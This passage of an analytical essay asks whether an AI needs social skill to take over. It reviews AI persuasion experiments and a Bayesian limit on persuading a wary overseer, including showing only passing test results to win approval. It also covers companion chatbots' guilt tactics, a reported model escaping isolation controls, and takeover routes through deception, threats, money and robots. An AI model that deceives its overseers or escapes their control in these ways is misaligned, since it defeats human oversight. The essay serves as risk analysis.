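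Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. They became better at science and at understanding people over the same years, as the first view predicts, but the second view predicts this too because their training text covered both subjects. A fairer test would train a system further on mathematics alone and measure whether it became better at predicting people. A large improvement would support Yudkowsky's view. If there were no improvement, developers would have more reason to think they could advance one skill without the other.

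Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted a different order in October 2023, saying he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". A plausible reason is that a chatbot can get a reaction from a user in seconds, while a new alloy may take months to test. If Altman is right, a system capable of a hard takeoff will probably already be able to manipulate people, and developers can't count on a period in which AI is brilliant at science but socially inept.

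Whether the forecast comes true depends on what "superhuman" means. Models have matched or beaten ordinary people in several persuasion experiments. A stricter standard would require them to beat the best human persuaders, or a professional campaign with months to work on its audience.

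## How far people can be persuaded

Even an AI that is more persuasive than any human might fail to persuade the technician, because there may be things that nobody could talk him into. This matters most for the late reading of the necessity claim, on which a boxed system eventually has to get something from overseers who would refuse if they understood. If people are hard enough to persuade, such a system stays boxed however clever it is.

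### Cats, emus and skill ceilings

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski mocked the idea that intelligence gives power over others. In his first example, Stephen Hawking wants his cat to get into its carrier, but he could spend his whole career on what motivates cats and still not be able to talk it into going in. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI on a server would also have no body and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants." In a second example, Einstein tries to force his cat into the carrier, and the cat fights back. The third is Australia's attempt in the 1930s to cull emus with army machine guns, which failed because the birds scattered.

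Some owners get a cat into a carrier by leaving the carrier open for a week with food inside, which takes hands but also some knowledge of what cats want. The comparison also understates what talking can achieve. Hawking's words have almost no effect on a cat because it can't follow an argument or believe a promise, but the technician can do both.

Cegłowski doubts that a far more intelligent AI could think like a person, any more than people can think like cats. His doubt is reasonable for an AI that knows only about metals. It is less convincing for language models, because they learn from human writing, and people have no similar record of how cats think.

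Cegłowski agrees with the old argument that such an AI could act only through people, but he takes this as a reason to think the AI would be weak.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think persuasion has a large "irreducible error", meaning that chance will make some attempts fail however skilled the persuader is. They also think trained people are already close to the limit of what skill can achieve.

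Their claim is about how high the ceiling on persuasive skill is. Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling, since even a superintelligence could only draw against a careful player. Chess has a much higher one. Some signs suggest that persuasion has a low ceiling. Successful salespeople seem to owe much of their success to finding people who already want to buy, and few politicians have risen to power repeatedly in very different settings. If success mostly comes from finding the right audience, a boxed system will struggle to persuade its overseers, because it can't choose them.

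People who think an AI could be far more persuasive than most humans often point to exceptional individuals such as the US president Lyndon Johnson, who was famous for winning over colleagues one at a time. An AI could prepare a separate case for every listener, which a politician addressing a crowd can't do. People also have conflicting wishes. The technician may want both to follow the rules and to be the man who rescued the project, and a persuader who noticed this could appeal to the second wish. These are reasons to expect that a persuader could do better than average, but they don't show how much better than Johnson one could do.

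### The limit for a rational listener

There is an exact limit to how far a perfectly rational listener can be persuaded. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of a defendant's guilt at 0.3 and convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 0.5. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

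The judge acquits everyone if she has no evidence, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if she has complete evidence. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each implicated defendant is then guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

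The prosecutor can't do any better, because a rational listener's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to the belief she started with. Suppose an overseer thinks a request is safe with probability p, and agrees only if that probability reaches t. If she agrees a fraction q of the time, those cases alone contribute at least q × t to the average, so

q × t ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ p/t.

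For the judge, p/t is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the alloy system asks for a network connection, and the overseer thinks there is a 2% chance that this is safe but wants to be 90% sure before approving it, the limit is 0.02/0.9, or about 2%. She would approve at most 22 out of 1,000 such requests, of which about 20 would be safe.

| Initial chance that the request is safe | Chance she needs before agreeing | Most often she can agree | Most unsafe requests she can approve |
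|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% | 5% |
| 2% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 90% | 2% | 0.2% |

How sure a judge must be before she convicts depends on what she has to lose. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a loss-averse judge, who minds convicting an innocent person more than she values a correct verdict. If a correct verdict is worth 1 to her, acquitting a guilty person is worth 0, and convicting an innocent one is worth -8, she will convict only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt.

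Lying doesn't raise the limit, because a rational listener who understands the speaker's motives takes possible lying into account. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication benefits the speaker more than honestly reporting the results of a well-chosen investigation. Their model excludes payments and anything else that changes what the listener stands to gain, so the limit doesn't apply to honest bargaining.

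Talking for longer doesn't help the system either if everything depends on a single fact, such as whether the system is trustworthy. The chance that the overseer's belief ever reaches 90% is still about 2%, whether she reads one message or ten thousand. Requests that depend on separate facts are more dangerous, because each gives the system another chance. If she approves an unsafe request 0.22% of the time, the chance that she approves at least one of 300 independent unsafe requests is about 49%.

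Even reaching the limit takes some knowledge of the listener. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly on the borderline, so if she actually needed to be 55% sure, it would never lead her to convict. A system with no social modelling might fall well short of p/t because it didn't know what would convince its overseers.

The system can exceed p/t only if the overseer reasons badly or is wrong about what the system is trying to do. Suppose a safe design passes a certain test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. Each pass triples the odds that a design is safe, so six passes in a row would raise the overseer's confidence in its safety from 2% to about 94%. If the system runs 20 tests on an unsafe design, it will get at least six passes about 58% of the time, and it can show her only those six. If she knew about the other 14 tests, she would be right to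 ignore the six passes. If she believes that the system ran only six tests, it can win her approval more than half the time, without any eloquence or insight into her feelings.

### Experiments against human persuaders

Real listeners make mistakes, so measuring how easily they can be persuaded takes experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human. The AI persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, had instructions to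 persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
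| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

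During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people. They could also look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that may have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average effect.

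The researchers then made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

### Where the advantage came from

People's ratings of their partners suggest that the AI's lead had come mostly from facts rather than sympathy. Slowing the AI down lowered its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings for how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. The tie alone doesn't show which mattered more, because short, slow replies leave less room for both facts and sympathy.

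The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of human and AI persuaders. This is a correlation, but it held among the humans too. Most human persuaders said they relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values than on facts, and their conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

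The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and people's sense that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner made up. The AI won mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, and there is little sign that it needed special insight into anyone's emotions. That counts against relying on emotional ineptitude to keep a system harmless. A boxed alloy system might know nothing about British politics or human feelings, but it could overwhelm its overseers with claims about alloys, the subject on which they are least able to check it.

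An earlier and larger set of experiments had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues, using eight different strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that sound more psychologically astute did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

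Personalisation also helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave some models people's initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some cases their age, gender and politics. This added less than half a point on average, so the models were nearly as persuasive without the knowledge of a particular victim that a swindler needs. Such knowledge might still matter over a longer relationship, or for a request that most people would refuse.

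In the same experiments, models trained with ten times as much computation were about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, raising the effect from 10 points to 20 would take more than a millionfold increase in computation. But how developers refine a model after its initial training can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to 9 when the researchers had it write several replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one likely to be most persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

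### When agreeing costs something

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional canvasser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

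The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. But people also rated it above the canvassers for empathy and nearly everything else the researchers asked about, so this experiment can't show which quality made the difference. The researchers note that information-heavy conversations worked less well in earlier research on getting people to take political action.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months after the first.

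Many people would give to charity anyway, so a better test of persuading people against their own interests is a quiz in which believing the persuader can cost them money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for getting them to choose an assigned answer, which had an even chance of being wrong. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. They chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% with a human persuader.

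When persuaders argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Those figures overstate the persuaders' influence, because people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Claude's misleading advice lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the humans' by about 8. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek V3, was also better than the humans at misleading people, though not clearly better overall.

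Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. When quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did well partly because it used words of complete certainty, such as "totally". The 2026 experiments don't support this as a general explanation, since the AI in them used fewer such words than the humans and still outperformed them.

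These results count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because trained people can't already be at the limit of persuasion in a text conversation if AI beats world champions at it. However, the tie at human speed suggests that trained people may be close to the limit of what anyone could do with the same few words. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also narrower, because it concerns persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticised earlier tests for asking people to give up nothing, or at most a £20 bonus. These results don't answer that criticism, because the stakes were only a quiz payment or a £1 bonus.

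### Emotional attachment

AI can also influence people through their feelings, and some companies sell chatbots that do. These companion chatbots play the part of a friend or partner, often for months. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six such apps said goodbye. In roughly 40% of them, the chatbot replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

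The researchers then tried these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. The fourteenfold increase is less impressive than it sounds, because people normally do almost nothing after saying goodbye and sending a few more messages takes little effort.

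Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues studied dependence over a longer period in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. The people who used it most ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

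The strongest signs of attachment have come when companies took a model away. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users described their companions as having died or changed personality. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, but complaints led it to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that roughly a quarter expressed attachment to it as a companion, though people who post in a campaign are not typical users. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that 0.1% of users chose it each day, which is still a lot of people when hundreds of millions use ChatGPT.

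There is no evidence that GPT-4o planned any of this. Its users grew fond of it and pressured OpenAI themselves. A system could therefore become harder to switch off even if it didn't manipulate its overseers, as long as enough other people objected. But OpenAI eventually retired the model, and keeping a chatbot available is a much smaller concession than giving it laboratories or money.

In rare cases, chatbots have encouraged people to commit serious crimes. In 2021 a man who intended to kill the Queen broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion, which had encouraged him. He was mentally ill and had told the chatbot of his plan, so the case is better evidence that a chatbot can encourage a vulnerable person than that it can talk a sceptical one into something new.

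### What this means for a wary overseer

The people in these experiments had little reason to resist persuasion. An overseer who thinks that a system might be dangerous, and who would lose her job or worse by releasing it, has much more reason to resist. A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is impressive for a policy that someone has hardly thought about, but an overseer whose support for releasing the system rose from 5 to 18 still wouldn't release it.

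An overseer might also deal with the same system for years, which would give her time to catch it in an error or a deception. The quiz takers followed Claude's advice less after a single bad argument. But years of conversation would give the system many chances to renew a persuasive effect that would otherwise fade. Nobody has run an experiment that long with an overseer's job at stake, and doing so ethically would be hard.

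An overseer doesn't have to win the argument to refuse. Cegłowski describes visitors in strange robes who make an apparently irrefutable case that a UFO is coming. A sensible person can fail to find the flaw and still send them away, because such visitors are usually wrong. An overseer could likewise decide in advance not to give the system a network connection, whatever it argues. This protects her from clever reasoning, but she would also refuse when the system has a good reason. If the system is useful, her employer may not tolerate that for long.

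Some people who work with AI are less guarded. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, found it a lawyer and went public, and Google dismissed him. He knew he was talking to a language model, and testing it was part of his job. However, he was one engineer among many, and LaMDA remained at Google. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test by the institute in July 2026 in which an AI agent tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve its code, and the maintainer refused.

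A system's chance of success depends heavily on how many people it can approach and how many of them must agree. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of giving in, independently of the others. A system that could approach 100 people, any one of whom could give it what it wanted, would succeed about 87% of the time. If it needed two particular people to agree, it would succeed about once in 2,500 attempts. In practice their decisions wouldn't be independent, since an argument that worked on one colleague might well work on the next, or the first colleague might help persuade the second.

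The p/t limit also protects an overseer only if she starts out suspicious. Suppose the alloy system has made 500 sensible requests for measurements and now asks for access to a supplier's database. If she already thinks there is a 95% chance that this is safe, and needs only 90% to approve it, she will agree without any persuasion.

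## Gaining resources without manipulating anyone

An overseer who approves a request because the last 500 were sensible may simply have good evidence that the system is useful, rather than having been tricked. Her decision is a problem for the old argument that only people can supply what a self-improving system needs, and that they won't supply it unless the system manipulates them.

A system might get resources without manipulation in at least four ways. People might give it access because it is useful, or it might pay or bargain for what it needs. In both cases, people have their own reasons to hand resources over. It might also gain access by technical means or invent technology that replaces human help, either of which might let it do without people's agreement.

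### Access that people grant because the system is useful

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that fifteen years earlier, sceptics said nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI much freedom. They replied that developers could bury a computer under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near it, but then it would be useless. People want AI for cures and new technology, so somebody has to act on what it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk only to a woman called Alice, who builds its designs without fully understanding them, so the AI can act in the world through her.

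They complain that people often mistake this for a claim that AI could manipulate even the most paranoid guard. They think a sufficiently smart AI probably could, but Alice doesn't need persuading, because her job is to build the AI's designs. So even two of the best-known critics of boxing don't rely on an AI having to manipulate anyone.

However, a boxed system can be fairly safe and useful in some fields. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, so the system could supply thousands of proofs without anyone having to trust it. Alice's machine is much harder to check. How much safety people give up by using a boxed system therefore depends on what they ask it for.

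Most developers haven't boxed their systems. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares found the idea of boxing "rather quaint", because companies were connecting their models to the internet and letting them run code. Microsoft and Apple were promoting assistants that could see people's emails, photos and calendars. Inside OpenAI, agents now do a large share of the research. A boxed system would have had to ask for a second server, but large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres because they expect AI to earn the money back.

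Competition makes isolation harder to maintain. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company held its AI back, a more reckless one would control the future. Suppose ten companies could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it isolated. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep their systems isolated is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

A system needs very little social skill to get access this way. Good manners may help it sell, but people will put up with a rude program that saves them money. If it already plans to misuse the access, it has to keep quiet about the plan. Deliberate silence can mislead people, so it may count as manipulation, but it takes hardly any skill beyond knowing that people would object to the plan.

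The main weakness of this route is that people usually grant narrow access and can withdraw it. Permission to read a calendar doesn't let an assistant run a factory. Millions of people might each give an AI a small permission without any one system gaining enough access to be dangerous.

### The partial return of isolation

OpenAI withdrew some internet access in October 2026 after a series of incidents (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In September, it had paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. Published accounts attribute that access to a technical cause and don't report that anyone was persuaded.

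Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that AI systems didn't get internet access during training, but by 2026 some of OpenAI's had it. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI ended this access because of the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the internet's security.

The new isolation applies mainly to models in development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in sealed environments during research, then relying on alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use them, and on protections against misuse and misalignment once the public does. The old argument was about a finished system trying to get out of its box, whereas OpenAI isolates unfinished models, and its staff take a model out when they want to use it.

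Models can still learn about people despite this isolation. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored copy of the web. They can't email anyone from it, but it presumably contains a huge amount of human conversation. Friedenbach wanted a system that was both boxed and socially ignorant, but this one is only boxed.

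### A scenario closer to the older picture

Some people still expect a single machine to surpass everyone suddenly. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended this view in 2025, arguing that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a small group may discover a much more powerful kind of learning algorithm. He cites the human brain as evidence. Evolution changed it fairly little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same basic brain design. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could train and run on a single gaming graphics card.

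Such a system would need almost no extra hardware to improve, so at first it would have no reason to manipulate anyone. Its makers might also fail to isolate it, because it would look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous.

One critic pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, roughly 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. This is a problem for Byrnes only if a computer has to store something for every connection. Another critic saw no reason to expect a better method soon if language models stall. A third commenter replied that experiments are getting cheaper, and estimated that about a lifetime of human brain computation cost $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030.

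Language models have also taken over a good deal of AI research since Byrnes predicted that they would stall, so his prediction looks less likely. Someone could still find a better method, and a system built with it would start out in a world with many computers for rent.

### Paying and bargaining

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky describes how AI systems might earn money from research or financial trading and use it to rent servers, since customers don't usually have to turn up in person. They could also recruit human allies through deception or threats, or by sincerely promising to treat those people well once AI was in charge.

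Buying something at a fixed price takes almost no understanding of people, because the price shows what the seller will accept. A seller of server time may not know what the buyer intends, but the buyer hasn't misled the seller if the seller never asked. If the seller refuses to deal with AI, an AGI needs a human partner or a false identity, and using a false identity is deception.

Bargaining with an individual is harder, because the system has to work out what that person wants and make its offer believable. Even a sincere system would have trouble convincing anyone of the promise Karnofsky describes, since someone who helps an AI gain power can't force it to keep its word afterwards. A truthful threat avoids this problem, though the system still needs some knowledge of what the victim fears. Such a threat isn't manipulation in the sense used here, because it neither misleads the victim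 nor bypasses their judgment.

The system must also be able to keep its earnings. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that it probably couldn't, because people own AI systems and don't need to pay them wages. Suppose each new copy costs $1,000 to set up and earns $1,000 a month after expenses. If the copies reinvest everything, their number doubles every month, and 100 copies become 409,600 in a year. If their owner takes 95%, their number grows by only 5% a month, and 100 copies become about 180. The owner may well spend that 95% on more AI too, but those copies would work for the owner.

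Other critics of takeover scenarios add that governments can freeze bank accounts and block transfers. A human partner could hold the money for the system, but the system would then depend on that partner's loyalty. The money would therefore be most useful for things the system could buy quickly and keep once it could no longer pay.

### Access by technical means

A system might also gain access that nobody offered or sold it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, models running with reduced safeguards got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Such a case contradicts the premise that only people can supply what a system needs.

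This route requires great skill with software and at least some connection to other computers, which the alloy system in its locked room doesn't have. It takes less social skill at the start than any of the other routes, but the system may need more once the owners discover what has happened and try to take their computers back.

Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might appear to work normally for a company while pursuing their own aims on its servers. If the owners left them running because of this false appearance, that would be manipulation, but it would depend mostly on knowing what the owners check and might require no insight into their feelings.

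A system that secretly controlled many computers would still depend on people, who supply the electricity, replace the parts and can shut down a data centre. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find somewhere safe from shutdown, but his examples often involve human allies who rent the buildings. A system that first gained resources by technical means might therefore need to bargain with people or deceive them later.

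### Replacing people with new technology

Advanced technology could in principle remove that dependence. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra imagines a superintelligence in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. These machines could then multiply without human workers.

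People would still have to help with the early research. They might do it willingly if they also wanted the machines, and the system would then have to do little more than give clear instructions. If they would object to its plans for the machines, it would have to hide those plans or find workers who didn't ask about them.

One critic of takeover scenarios objects that new technology takes much more than intelligence, including suitable materials, precise equipment and repeated tests. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but progress hasn't obviously sped up.

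A reader replied that a society of AI systems would think and communicate much faster than people do, so ideas would build up faster. Faster thinking would shorten some delays more than others. If a project takes ten years, four for thinking and six for building and testing, instant thinking would cut it to six years. Better simulations might replace some tests, but only where the system already understood the materials well enough to simulate them. The F-35's fifteen years may also be a poor guide to how quickly a determined group could build something simpler.

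### When numbers replace exceptional skill

Karnofsky argues that a huge number of AI systems with roughly human ability would be dangerous enough. The usual takeover story instead involves a single system with extraordinary abilities, such as Bostrom's superpowers. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the many systems are trying to overthrow humanity together, and considers only whether they could succeed.

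His calculation relies on AI being much more expensive to train than to run. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 317 million years in total. That is enough to run 317 million copies for a year, or about 6% of the world's working-age population.

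The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a commenter objects that the first human-level systems might run perhaps fifty times slower than people. Training might also take far fewer than 10^30 operations, since according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26. If a human-level system took only 10^26, the same computers could run far fewer copies.

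| Operations used in training | Copies running for a year | Human-speed equivalent if each is fifty times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 317 million | 6.3 million |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 630 |

A population of copies at the smaller figures looks much less like a rival civilisation. Those figures may be too low for a large company, which can own far more computers than it uses for one training run. Karnofsky also expects the first copies to earn money for more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines, which could bring their number into the billions.

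Karnofsky compares the AI systems to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Their lack of bodies on Earth would not be very reassuring. He also doubts it would help if many companies and governments had their own AI, because he assumes the systems would side with one another.

This argument makes exceptional social skill less necessary, but it still assumes some social skill. Karnofsky's systems can do anything a remote worker can, including negotiating and managing people, and they use this ability to recruit allies. Three hundred million copies that didn't understand people would still be a formidable research workforce, but they would have to rely on purchases, technical access and machinery for everything else.

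Grace mainly objects to the idea that intelligence produces power by itself. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from knowledge and tools that other people built up. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So an AI slightly smarter than one person shouldn't be expected to outdo a whole society.

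This is a strong objection to a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system, but a much weaker one to a takeover by hundreds of millions of them. Grace accepts that a large enough group could be as capable as a society. She doubts that they would all work together for their own benefit, since developers would build most of them to do other jobs. Karnofsky counts the available workers and assumes that they cooperate.

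Grace also argues that what people can do depends on their place in society. AI systems might have no property, votes or legal rights, and people might distrust them because nobody could verify their goals. Among humans, intelligence doesn't reliably overcome other disadvantages. By the estimates Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Yudkowsky would reply that differences in human intelligence are tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. Grace thinks differences among people are often large, as in chess.

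Persuasion might be most useful for overcoming this lack of rights. Grace imagines AI systems that own nothing and speak very movingly, so there is a constant risk that people will give them power because they claim to be an oppressed minority. AI has already been more persuasive than expert humans in experiments, though winning legal rights would take far more than changing someone's rating of a policy.

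She also points out that much of the case for AI takeover would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do things no individual can, yet they haven't taken over the world. One possible reason is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems could avoid this limit only to the extent that they didn't need human workers.

### How long AI would depend on human labour

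In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a way to measure this dependence. She describes a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. If everyone died of a plague, the systems would have to keep the power stations running, mine raw materials, make new chips and repair the machines that did all this.

In her exchange with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

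Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks the main limit on humanoid robots is what they can understand, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand can pick up a fragile object without crushing it and can heal after a cut, while a robot may need a new motor after a week. After seeing delivery robots work well on a university campus, Lee expected them to spread quickly, but six years later they still weren't everywhere.

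If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made 100 million by the fourteenth year and a billion by the seventeenth. This is close to Lee's estimate that going from a good prototype to that many robots would take ten to twenty years. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's robots are good enough to count as that prototype.

Reliability matters more as the number of robots grows. If each robot breaks down once a week, a population of AI systems that needs 1,000 robots has to make about 143 repairs a day, and one that needs ten million has to make about 1.4 million.

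Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. If every worker in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the textbooks and machines remained, he thinks it might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on these skills, and that a very capable system could learn the rest by trial and error. Her argument is more convincing for chip factories, where automation might be very profitable, than for the thousands of small suppliers they depend on.

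AI may need far fewer people long before it can do without them entirely. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces could follow an AI's instructions to do whatever the robots couldn't. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. But he accepts that an AI could direct human workers this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, if the workers put up with it.

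Whether an AGI would need social skill to pose a hard-takeoff risk depends a great deal on how many people it relies on. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. A system that still needed that many would have to run something like a country, which takes considerable social skill. If it needed only a few hundred, it might manage by paying or threatening them.

Clark's claim in *Import AI 462* (2026) that "true takeover requires human redundancy" is right about human extinction, at least for a system that wants to survive, but wrong about takeover in general. Such a system would lose its power supply soon after killing the people who maintained it. But dictators also depend on the work of the people they rule, and they can still hold power over them for decades. An AI could therefore take over long before it was self-sufficient, though it would need some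 way to keep people working for it.

### Where social skill matters at each stage

The need for social skill changes between the first improvement and a takeover. In the table, social skill includes honest persuasion and management as well as manipulation, so a stage can require it even if the system doesn't need to deceive anyone.

| Stage | When social skill is required | When it is only helpful | What could replace it |
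|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | The system needs more computers and their owners are reluctant | Developers already want better AI | Better software on the computers it has |
| Access | The system is boxed and its overseers would refuse if they understood its aims | People already want to connect it | Usefulness or technical means |
| Money and computing power | It has to negotiate, or find someone to hold property for it | It can buy at fixed prices and keep its earnings | Technical access to computers |
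| Physical work | It depends on many people who could refuse to work | Its employer already pays people to follow its instructions | Reliable robots or self-copying machines |
| Overcoming opposition | It needs human allies, or has to govern people afterwards | It is already much stronger than its opponents | Very large numbers of AI systems with their own machinery, or decisive new weapons |
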